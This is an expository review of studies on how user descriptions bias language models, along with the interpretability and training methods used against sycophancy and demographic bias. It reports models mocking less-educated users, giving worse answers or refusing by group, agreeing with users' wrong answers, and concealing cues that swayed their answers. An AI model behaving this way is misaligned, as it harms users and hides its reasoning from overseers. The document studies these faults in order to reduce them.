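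The accuracy figures below come from matched biographies of Americans and Iranians. Within each pair, only the education differed. The refusal rates cover a wider set of users and questions, with all foreign users pooled.

| User | Science questions correct | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No biography | 95.6% | 3.6% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| American, little schooling | 91.7% | 3.0% |
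| Iranian or other foreign, highly educated | 94.8% | 3.8% |
| Iranian or other foreign, little schooling | 69.3% | 10.9% |

Little schooling lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the American user, and being Iranian did not lower it for the educated user. If those effects added up, the model would have answered about 92% of questions correctly for the Iranian user with little schooling. It answered 69% correctly. Refusals followed the same pattern. An experiment that varied one trait at a time, like the one by Weeber and colleagues, could have missed most of this combined effect.

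Gender had a smaller effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues changed only the name in some biographies, and Claude's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions was about 2 points lower for women.

They also read the models' refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. Some replies imitated broken English. When a user asked how to beat inflation, Claude wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters."

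In that reply, the model speaks as the villager instead of addressing him. The prompt placed a first-person biography directly before the question without saying that it described the user, so Claude may have taken the biography as a role to play. Vijjini and colleagues saw the same confusion and worded their prompts to avoid it. Some of the mockery may therefore be clumsy role-play. A real user would still find such a reply insulting, but he would be less likely to get one from a product that clearly labels whose profile it is.

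The biographies are also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. The Russian villager says "book learning not my strong", and the Texan drops his g's. Fang and colleagues instead used a plain sentence about dropping out of high school, which made no significant difference to three newer models. Those models may be fairer, or the result may differ because the sentence contained no dialect. Testing them with the original biographies would be an easy way to find out, but nobody appears to have done so.

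### Decisions about patients and job applicants

Omar and colleagues tested nine models' decisions about patients in 1,000 emergency department cases, each written in 32 sociodemographic versions, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless than for the reference group, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

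A ratio of six or seven could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, which would have very different consequences for a hospital. Counting recommendations also doesn't show who is better off, because more imaging for the rich looks like a benefit, while an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes the patient to risk. Some labels may be relevant. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital because he has nowhere to recover, but it is much harder to see why a gay patient with the same symptoms would need a psychiatric assessment.

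*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that the type and size of medical bias varied with the model and the task. Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. Differences by education were less common than those by sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial and gender bias in hiring decisions both reversed direction between older and newer models. It adapts a method economists use to study employers, in which employers receive matched fictitious applications from different groups. The study tested 14 models released over three years, with 24,024 paired postings for each. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

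An average over all 14 models could therefore look fair even if most of them were biased. An employer also can't assume that a new model disadvantages the same applicants as the one it replaces.

A sample this large can detect very small gaps, so significance alone says little about what applicants lose. If d is the share of pairs in which the two applicants get different answers and n the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is about

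√(d/n) = √(0.05/24,024) ≈ 0.0014

when answers differ in 5% of pairs. A gap of 0.3 percentage points would then be significant, although it would amount to three extra phone screens per 1,000 applicants.

Other hiring studies disagree about who benefits. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions, but it also cites a contrary result. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) similarly argues that, in audits of model decisions, the effects of the test instrument are comparable in size to demographic bias. The hiring-manager prompt is part of that instrument, since it gives the model a role as well as an applicant to judge.

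### When a model assumes what a group believes

Bias and sycophancy can occur in the same answer. Suppose a model answers yes when a non-binary user asks whether the government should raise taxes on high earners, but no when a man sends the same message. Weeber and colleagues found that non-binary users did get more liberal answers to political questions under some cues, although these questions produced few significant differences overall.

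The model may have inferred from the user's gender that they lean left, then given the answer a left-leaning user would like. The inference would be stereotyping, because gender doesn't determine anyone's opinion on tax. Fitting the answer to that inferred belief would be sycophancy, although the three-condition rule for sycophancy requires the user to state or imply a belief, and this user did neither.

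The second step would be a flaw even if the first were accurate. If 80% of a group favoured the tax, the model would misjudge one user in five. The other four would get an answer chosen to please them, not because a better argument supported it. If the model asked users for their opinion first, it would no longer rely on a stereotype, but its answers would still be sycophantic.

A further message in which the user says they are non-binary and think taxes are already too high could help distinguish the two possibilities. If the model now says no, it is probably following the user's apparent opinion, and used the stereotype only when it had no better evidence of that opinion. If it still says yes, the group label affects the answer regardless of the user's opinion. Weeber and colleagues didn't run this test. In the student study by Jain and colleagues, replies moved towards users' politics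 when the model could describe those politics accurately, which fits the first possibility better.

A model can stereotype a user without being sycophantic. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, a villager with little schooling asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude declined to answer and said the question was unrelated to fishing, old cars and folk music. It made an assumption about what such a person needs to know, but the villager had expressed no opinion for it to agree with.

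Models can also be sycophantic without stereotyping. In Kelley and Riedl's exam test, models accepted wrong answers stated by the user, and a random description of the user barely changed how often they did so.

Sandbagging here means endorsing misconceptions or giving worse information when the user seems uneducated. It is harder to classify. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training could encourage it, because human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs. A model that repeats a myth to a villager because it assumes he believes it is both stereotyping and sycophantic. As this account would predict, GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost more accuracy with less educated users on questions designed to elicit falsehoods than on the rest of the same test. But any distraction is also most likely to produce a myth on those questions.

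### Which differences are fair

Some researchers consider it useful for a model to adapt its answers to a user's group. Weeber and colleagues cite evidence that this makes answers more helpful, and give a medical example in which ignoring sex would be dangerous. Extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men, but they are heart attack symptoms for many women. The objection is that a group average is weak evidence about one person, and that the user may not have asked for an adapted answer and can't compare it with the answers other people get.

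Much of this disagreement disappears once the task is specified. If an answer can be checked and doesn't depend on who asks, a gap in accuracy is a fault under either view. A medical claim in a news article is true or false for everyone, yet Weeber and colleagues found significant differences between groups in six of 18 comparisons on such claims.

For a question like the one about heart attacks, the fair test is whether each group gets the answer that is right for it. Most of the differences on Weeber and colleagues' health questions can't be justified this way, because doctors had checked that the right answers didn't depend on the user's demographics. Ten of the 18 comparisons still showed significant differences, though Weeber and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer may depend on demographics in some cases.

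Sorting questions into categories takes judgement. Fang and colleagues asked annotators whether two people with different profiles would answer a question differently if both were trying to be correct. They dropped the question if at least 20% of the judgements were yes. This test measures whether people expect disagreement, and that expectation may rest on a stereotype about how poor people feel.

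Salary advice has no single correct answer to check it against. When users stated their age, the models recommended up to $5,000 more for older groups. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models may assume older people have more experience, which many employers would accept as a reason for higher pay. A researcher could test this by telling the models that a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both have ten years of experience in the job. If the gap remains, age itself is affecting the recommendation.

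That method works whenever an identity is a proxy for a fact the prompt could have included, such as income in a loan decision or symptoms in a diagnosis. It doesn't work for the tax question, because no fact about the user would make one answer correct. For that question, a model can adapt its examples to the user and still give every user the same arguments on both sides.

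## What happens inside the model, and training against it

A description of the user could make a model less accurate by disturbing its internal information about which answer is true, or by changing which answer it gives while leaving that information intact. In the second case, the model still has the right answer available, so training only has to get the model to use it.

Work on this question goes back at least to 2024, when Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied how a user's persona affects a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions.

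### Whether the model still holds the right answer

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. To build a probe for truth, they give the model questions with true and false answers, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell the true answers from the false ones. If it succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about which answers are true.

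Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B, using a test of common misconceptions and 18 user identities, such as a teenager, a Hindu and an unemployed person. Their probes read the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another. The probes on the ten best heads averaged 86% to 87% accuracy for every identity, while the accuracy of the model's own answers differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. They conclude that identity affects how the model chooses an answer but not its knowledge.

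Averaging the probe scores over ten heads may account for part of this contrast, because an average normally varies less than a single score. The standard deviation across identities was 1.12% of the mean for the model's answers and 0.33% for the probes, a ratio of about 3.4. If the ten heads varied independently, averaging would reduce the variation by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The heads process the same questions, so they probably aren't independent and the true reduction is smaller. Showing how much each head varied by itself would have made the comparison fairer.

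A probe can also find information that the model never uses, so the activations might contain a trace of the right answer that doesn't affect later layers, with or without a user description. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of knowledge, telling true statements from false ones. It provides little evidence about long calculations or refusals, which made up much of the damage in the tests by Akpinar and colleagues.

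### When the user states a wrong answer

Studies of sycophancy have gone further, because researchers can compare a user who is right with one who is wrong. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) examined twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study ranked each model's attention heads twice, once by how differently they reacted to true and false statements, and once by how differently they reacted to users with correct and incorrect opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the rankings shared 13 of their top 15, when chance would give about one. The models therefore seem to register a user's error much as they register any false statement, even if they then agree with the user.

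When Pandey disabled the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, its rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements stayed at about 70%. These heads apparently help the model avoid sycophantic agreement, but it can judge isolated statements without them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also held steady, but at 50%, the rate expected from guessing on true-or-false questions, so it isn't evidence that Qwen3-8B can judge statements without the heads.

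Meta's later training of the same base model cut sycophancy from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B. The overlap between the two lists of heads changed little (79% and 71%). The training seems to have changed how the model uses the error signal more than the signal itself. Pandey suggests that some prompts might therefore bring the sycophancy back, but didn't test this.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions. When the user said "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

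They used the logit lens to see when this happened. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, showing which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Llama 3.1 8B developed a preference for the correct answer from around layers 16 to 19 of its 32 when the prompt left out the user's opinion, but never developed a strong one when the opinion was included.

This is compatible with Pandey's finding because the two methods detect different things. The logit lens shows only information that already favours one of the answers, while Pandey's method also picks up a signal that a claim is false. A model can represent the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia as false without yet favouring Canberra.

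Neither result proves that the internal differences cause the agreement. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Wang, Li and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with those from the prompt without an opinion, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. They patched layer 32, however, which is the model's last. After it, the model only converts activations into words, so the swap is close to swapping the answers themselves. (The paper places the greatest difference between the prompts at layer 23 in one passage and layer 32 in another.)

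*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a more informative version, run on Gemma 2 2B. The unpatched model avoided the user's wrong answer 49% of the time. Patching layer 20 alone raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%, so the user's opinion seems to affect the model's answer through many layers.

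The 86% is about as high as the score can go, because Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these questions wrong even when nobody suggests an answer. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will pick the user's option by chance 13% of the time.

The findings above all concern questions with a correct answer. Pandey found that agreement on contested opinions involves many of the same heads, but with a different pattern of activity. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the internal patterns for factual and opinion sycophancy are more unified in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B. Training a model to resist factual errors may therefore help less on moral and political questions, and the size of that gap could depend on the model.

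### Four explanations and their predictions

If the model keeps most of its knowledge, something else must explain why a description changes its answer. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant text distracts the model | Any text of similar length does similar harm, and the errors have no common direction |
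| The model confuses the user's identity with its own | The effect shrinks when the prompt makes clear whom the description concerns |
| The model infers what the user wants to hear | Answers move towards the user's view, and a description that implies no view does little |
| The model applies learned stereotypes | The effect depends on the group, and also appears when the description concerns a third person |

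Distraction can't be the main explanation for sycophancy. A passage about Washington didn't make models more open to the user's position, and a profile of the wrong person hardly increased inappropriate agreement. Distraction could still explain some general losses in performance, such as GPT-OSS 20B's large drop when unrelated text came before questions about emotions.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a cue that would help to separate distraction from sycophancy. The cue is a trivial fact about one of the wrong options, and the prompt presents this fact as possibly irrelevant. It draws attention to the option without suggesting that anyone favours it.

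Akpinar and colleagues found confusion about identity in very few of the cases they examined, but it may matter more where the wording is ambiguous. Wang, Li and colleagues found that changing "I" to "they" in the description of the person with the opinion lowered sycophancy by an average of 13.6 points. This is consistent with a model that tends to agree with the user, because the opinion is no longer the user's. It is also consistent with confusion, because the model could read a prompt that begins "As an expert in abstract algebra, I" as a description of its own role. Clearly labelling the first-person text as the user's message would help to show which explanation is right.

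Wang, Li and colleagues also varied the user's claimed expertise from beginner to expert, which changed each model's sycophancy rate by at most 4.4%. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should follow an expert more often than a beginner. The result therefore supports the third explanation, at least for these small models.

They also claim that models don't represent the user's expertise at all, because the activations for the three levels of expertise overlapped. But their analysis kept only the few dimensions in which the prompts differed most. The prompts that mention expertise share much wording that the plain opinion lacks, so their activations would probably cluster together even if the model did represent expertise. A probe trained to distinguish beginners from experts would be a better test.

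The clearest evidence for the fourth explanation comes from hiring, where the model has no user to please. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, saying the candidate belonged to an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Neutralising race-related activity inside the models removed most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks had identified that activity from entirely different texts, so the college names must have affected the decisions partly through associations with race, and not only through other differences between the colleges.

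The explanations can also combine, as when a model infers a political view from a user's gender and then agrees with it. To fix the problem, a developer may not need to know which explanation applies, because consistency training targets the changed answer regardless of its cause.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the original. The version that works on the model's answers has three steps.

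1. Build a counterfactual pair. The clean prompt asks "What is 2 + 2?" with two options, and the altered prompt adds that the user likes the wrong one.
2. Record the model's own answer to the clean prompt.
3. Train the model to give that answer to the altered prompt.

Nobody has to write target answers for this method, so the training data can't be out of date or come from a weaker model. But the method works only if the model's answer to the clean prompt is good. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it to the altered prompt too.

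Irpan and colleagues compared this with a new version that works on activations. The two prompts end with the same words, so the model's activations for those words can be compared directly. Training reduces

average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the original model. The average covers all layers and all the words that the two prompts share at the end. The model never trains on an answer at all.

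Researchers trained five models on pairs in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and its accuracy on the ordinary exam.

| Model | Avoids wrong answer: before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations | Exam: before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
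| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, mostly without losing exam accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, gained 3 points from training on answers. Its gain from training on activations was within the margin of error, and its exam score fell by 2.5 points.

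Gemini also had less room to improve. Allowing for answers that match the user's option by chance, as in the patching experiment, its best possible score was about 97%. Training on answers closed about 30% of the gap to that score, and 34% to 45% of the equivalent gap for the Gemma models, so more than half of the user's influence remained in every model. Zhao and colleagues also got only weak results from adversarial training on their finance questions.

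The two versions seem to solve the problem differently. When Gemma 3 4B was trained on answers, its activations for the clean and altered prompts moved further apart, although its answers became more alike. Perhaps the model still detects the user's suggestion but has learned to discount it.

The altered prompts stated a preference for one option, the kind of text that had the largest effects in earlier experiments. They didn't describe the user's age, religion or job. The method should apply to such descriptions, because "I am a retired teacher" can form a counterfactual pair just as easily, but these results don't show how well it would work. Imran and colleagues cite Gautam and colleagues, who used consistency training to reduce persona drift, a model's tendency to slip out of its assigned character. They also cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can make existing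 misalignment worse.

### Training a model not to mention the influence

Training a model to copy whole clean answers may teach it to stop mentioning the user's suggestion while still following it. The clean prompt doesn't contain a suggestion, so the clean answer never mentions one. If the model learned this habit, the user would lose a warning that was already rare in the finance experiments.

Imran and colleagues found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. For questions on which a cue had moved the model to a wrong answer, they counted how often its response referred to the cue. Training on answers substantially reduced these references in both models, including for kinds of cue that weren't in the training data. Training on clean prompts alone, as a control, didn't have this effect.

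Their alternative, rate matching, rewards the model only for how often it picks the cued option. The model answers each prompt many times, and each answer to the altered prompt earns

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is the share of answers that pick the cued option on the altered prompt, p₀ is the share on the clean prompt, and T is 1 if this answer picks it and 0 if not. Suppose the model picks the cued option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and an answer that doesn't earns 0.35 × 0.4, or 0.14. The reward ignores everything else in the response, so the model has no direct incentive to hide the cue's influence.

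On cues not used in training, rate matching reduced Llama's switches to the cued answer about as much as training on answers did. It also reduced switches in GPT OSS 20B, where training on answers brought no significant average reduction. Rate matching didn't significantly reduce references to any of these cues, but it did reduce GPT OSS 20B's references to the cue used in training, so the problem partly remains.

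The test questions were extremely hard. Before training, Llama answered 13% of them correctly without a cue and GPT OSS 20B answered 11%. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when a model has no good answer of its own, which is probably when a cue has the most influence. Each model also answered each test prompt only once, so some of the switches were due to chance. The method also takes a lot of computation. It used only 64 training questions, but it needed 128 answers to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 answers in total, compared with 2,048 examples for training on answers.

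Rate matching has the advantage of not needing a clean prompt, so it could be used when identity is implicit in someone's dialect and a researcher can't delete it. The training would pull all groups towards a common rate. If that rate is the average, the groups that had been getting the best answers could end up with worse ones. A developer can instead use the best group's rate as the target.

### Editing activations

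Developers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. One reason to do this is that instructions often fail. In the Japanese study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, all five models remained biased after being told to ignore the candidate's name and gender. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions worked with simple prompts but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's description of its culture. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

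Their method starts by averaging the model's activations over texts that signal one group, then over texts that signal the other. The difference between the averages gives a direction associated with race or gender, after some rescaling. While the model reads a résumé, the method moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (a vector of length 1), v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint. If the two groups average 2 and 6, b is 4, and activations at 2.5 and 5.5 both move to 4. The part of the activation at right angles to u stays the same.

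Karvonen and Marks applied this to four open-weight models, at every layer and every word. The gaps between groups fell to less than 1 percentage point in most conditions and less than 2.5 in all. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

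The directions came from short synthetic scenarios but worked on real résumés, which is encouraging because Nguyen and Tan's earlier attempt generalised poorly between prompts. The evidence is still narrow, since the résumés came from information technology and the method covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so employers who use a commercial model through its public interface can't apply it.

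Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for examining its internals. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either.

### When the description is relevant

A lender may want its model to ignore "The applicant is a Muslim woman" but still account for "The applicant is sixteen". Consistency training and activation editing could both make a model ignore relevant details along with irrelevant ones.

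Irpan and colleagues warn about this, and they saw something similar in an experiment where they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse harmful requests disguised, for example, as role-play. Training on answers cut the success rate of such attacks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered, among those that looked harmful, also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. Those sets contain only about 100 prompts each, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples to the training would help. When trained on activations instead, the model refused fewer harmless requests but resisted far fewer attacks.

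Ordinary exam scores can't reveal the equivalent problem with user descriptions, because exam questions rarely depend on who is asking. A proper test would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the user description. In some pairs the description would be irrelevant and the answers should match, while in others it would be relevant and the answers should differ, as when a child and an adult need different doses of a medicine. The second kind is necessary because a model that ignored every description would get full marks on the first.

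Developers could also train on both kinds of pair, but they would have to decide which descriptions are relevant to which questions. That is difficult even for a system that handles each question separately. For example, Zhang and colleagues' prompt-rewriting method removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

Activation editing is cruder in one respect, because it neutralises gender in every word of the prompt, even where gender is relevant. An edit that makes hiring fairer could also hide a patient's sex when the model is assessing symptoms of a heart attack. But an operator can turn the edit on for résumés and off for medical questions, whereas consistency training changes the model for every task.

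## Defences that change the prompt or the memory

Most developers who build on a commercial model can't retrain it or edit its activations, but they can change the text it receives. They can add an instruction, delete a description, store different memories, or check outside text before the model reads it.

### Instructions to be objective

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt. Before their main experiments, Akpinar and colleagues tested the three Claude models with and without an instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant. They measured the relative change in accuracy when an unrelated user description came before the question. On SimpleQA, the instruction reduced this change from 89.16% to 57.93% for Sonnet 3 and from 22.14% to 0.3% for Sonnet 3.5.

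These percentages look large partly because the models answered few SimpleQA questions correctly to begin with. Sonnet 3's 57.93% loss is a fall from 12.17% correct to 5.12%, or about 7 points. An 89% loss from the same starting point would leave just over 1% correct.

When the description matched the question, the instruction also reduced the change in Sonnet 3.5's results from 4.5% to 1.2% on GPQA and from 1.6% to 0.5% on TabFact. But it didn't prevent the losses described earlier, such as those on medical research questions.

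Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". They measured personalisation bias over 18 identities for three models on four benchmarks: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions), AmbigQA (ambiguous questions, for which the model must list the possible readings and answers) and StrongReject (harmful requests that the model should refuse). Bias fell in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and rose in the other five.

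On average, the instruction reduced bias by 11% on TruthfulQA, 73% on MMLU-Pro and 10% on AmbigQA, and increased it by 32% on StrongReject. One model, gpt-oss-20B, accounts for most of the change on MMLU-Pro and StrongReject. Without that model, the average would be a 2% reduction on MMLU-Pro and an 8% reduction on StrongReject.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested three remedies for assigned roles on their nine open-weight models. The first told the model that expertise and education should shape its answer, but that irrelevant details shouldn't affect the answer's quality. The second had the model answer without a role and then revise that answer in the role. The third combined the two. Over all nine models, the remedies did not improve robustness to names and favourite colours, and they made expert roles less useful.

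The two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, became more robust, and their expert roles kept their advantage. Revising an earlier answer still made the role's education and expertise matter less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first answer acts as an anchor, so a model that has just solved a problem is less able to play someone who couldn't. This would make simulated students less realistic, but it would be useful for a tutor given a humble background only to sound friendly.

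### Removing the description

Zhang and colleagues' own method, identity-robust generation, deletes an irrelevant description before the prompt reaches the answering model. For example, if a user introduces herself as a high school student and then asks, "What is the sign of the covenant for Jewish males?", the method deletes the introduction.

1. **Detect the identity terms.** A small program called GLiNER2 looks for words about age, race, religion, education and similar attributes. Here it should mark "high school student", "Jewish" and "males".
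2. **Test whether each one matters.** A language model decides whether removing the term would change which facts or rules determine the answer. The user's schooling makes no difference, but the question is about a Jewish practice for males.
3. **Remove the irrelevant terms.** The same model deletes the shortest clause that expresses the irrelevant identity and leaves the rest alone. If it is unsure about a term, it keeps it. This leaves "What is the sign of the covenant for Jewish males?"
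4. **Answer the shortened question.** The answer is circumcision, whoever asked.
5. **Adapt the style and verify the content.** This step is optional. A model may rewrite the answer for a high school student, changing only the presentation. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the original answer.

The table compares the average change in personalisation bias under the instruction and under steps 1 to 4. The last three columns give each model's bias, in points, before and after those steps.

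| Benchmark | Instruction alone | Identity-robust generation | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | −11% | −77% | 0.89 → 0.15 | 1.50 → 0.35 | 0.86 → 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro | −73% | −89% | 0.35 → 0.17 | 4.48 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.20 |
| AmbigQA | −10% | −73% | 0.40 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| StrongReject | +32% | −57% | 0.38 → 0.18 | 0.83 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.20 |

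Deleting the description reduced bias in all 12 combinations, and always by more than the instruction did. But most of the biases were already small. On the 790 TruthfulQA questions, deletion cut the gap between Llama's score under a typical identity and the average from about seven questions to about one. Only gpt-oss-20B on MMLU-Pro improved by more than 1.2 points.

Much of the 89% reduction on MMLU-Pro also comes from that exception, gpt-oss-20B. Without it, the reduction would be 59%. The model's bias of 4.48 points may result from the 512-token limit that Zhang and colleagues set on every reply. A model that reasons at length could run out of tokens on hard questions, and if some identities made it write more, they would lower its score without making its reasoning worse.

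The reductions are also less surprising than they look, because once the method has removed the 18 identities from a question, the 18 prompts are identical and the scores can differ only through faulty rewriting or random variation. Deleting every sentence that began with "I am" would have worked about as well on most of these questions, but recognising when a description should stay is more difficult.

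Two of the paper's authors checked 500 rewritten TruthfulQA questions and accepted 98.8% of them. Some of the rejected rewrites removed a term the question needed. Others kept an irrelevant detail because it was on a related topic, such as "I am a full-time worker" before a question about whether Americans work longer hours than they used to. But the researchers had added the identities without regard to the question, so they were rarely relevant. The check is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would delete a relevant detail, such as a patient's age in a question about a dose.

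Removing the identities didn't make the answers worse. On all four benchmarks, Llama's score was within 0.3 points of its score on questions that had never contained an identity.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three phrases from real chatbot conversations on Llama. The table shows how much each phrase changed Llama's TruthfulQA accuracy, in points.

| Phrase before the question | No defence | Instruction | Identity-robust generation |
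| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I am interning at a company." | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| "I was born in 1985." | 2.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| "As a father," | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

For the phrase about the year of birth, a one-sentence instruction worked as well as the whole procedure. The two differed by 0.03 points, which is much less than one question. But the instruction had no effect on the phrase about the intern, and a developer can't easily predict which phrases it will work on.

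The method needs a detection program and at least one more language model call than an ordinary answer. Adapting and checking the style adds more calls. The best reason to include the style step is that asking a model directly to suit its style to the reader can bring the bias back. When Zhang and colleagues did this for high school students and people with PhDs, bias increased on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA. With the verified version, the reading level still varied but bias stayed low. They measured reading level with a formula based on sentence and word length, which can't show whether a simpler answer left out a warning.

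Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't deal with implicit cues, such as writing style or earlier conversations. The rewriting would therefore leave dialect in place, even though dialect may have contributed to the worst treatment of less educated users in earlier experiments. An opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B" would also reach the model unchanged, because it contains no identity term.

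### Asking a blinded copy

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) has the model query a copy of itself that hasn't been given the biasing fact. This is quite different from telling the model to ignore a fact that is still in its prompt.

To ignore a fact it has already read, a model has to estimate what it would have answered without it. Suppose a loan application mentions that the applicant is a Muslim woman, and the instructions say to disregard this. The model can't check whether her religion made it stricter. It may correct too little, or correct too much and approve a loan it would have refused to anyone else. A blinded copy of the model receives only the income and debts, so it has no such estimate to make.

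The operator can also compare the model's answers to the copy and the original, which form a counterfactual pair. If the model approves the loan when given the copy but refuses it when given the original, the description may have affected the decision, although a single disagreement could be chance.

Someone still has to decide what to hide, which is the same problem as in step 2 above. If the lender hides "The applicant is sixteen", the copy may approve a loan that the lender can't legally make. The copy may also use other details, such as the name of a women's college, to infer what the operator hid.

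The original model might also overrule the copy. In a similar remedy, a model first answered without a role and then revised its answer, but this did not improve robustness in the smaller models. Giving a model the unbiased answer may therefore not be enough if it can change that answer afterwards. For a yes-or-no decision, the operator can avoid this by using the copy's answer directly.

### Changing what memory saves

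Deleting descriptions from stored memory is a poor solution, since users want an assistant to remember things. Bensal and colleagues instead tried to make memories less misleading. They compared three remedies for Mem0, which often saved a user's misconception without the assistant's correction.

- **A warning.** The prompt says that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions, and tells the model to judge the question as a neutral observer.
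- **The assistant's turns.** The researchers labelled the assistant's messages as the user's before sending them to Mem0, which encouraged it to save the corrections too.
- **Prose summaries.** GPT-5.2 replaced Mem0's short notes with a summary of the conversation that recorded who had said what.

To check whether each remedy damaged useful memory, they used 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten very long conversations. The table gives percentages.

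| Remedy | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Recall questions correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3 | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Warning | 2.4 | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Assistant's turns | 2.2 | 20.3 | 75.2 |
| Prose summaries | 1.3 | 12.8 | 75.7 |

Summaries worked best and slightly improved recall. They were 15% to 25% as long as the original text, about the same as the memory systems' notes, so greater length doesn't explain the result. In a separate test, Bensal and colleagues varied the length of the summaries and found no consistent effect on sycophancy. The content of a summary seems to matter more than its length. The 12.8% with summaries is still about twice the 6.1% they measured with the whole conversation in the prompt.

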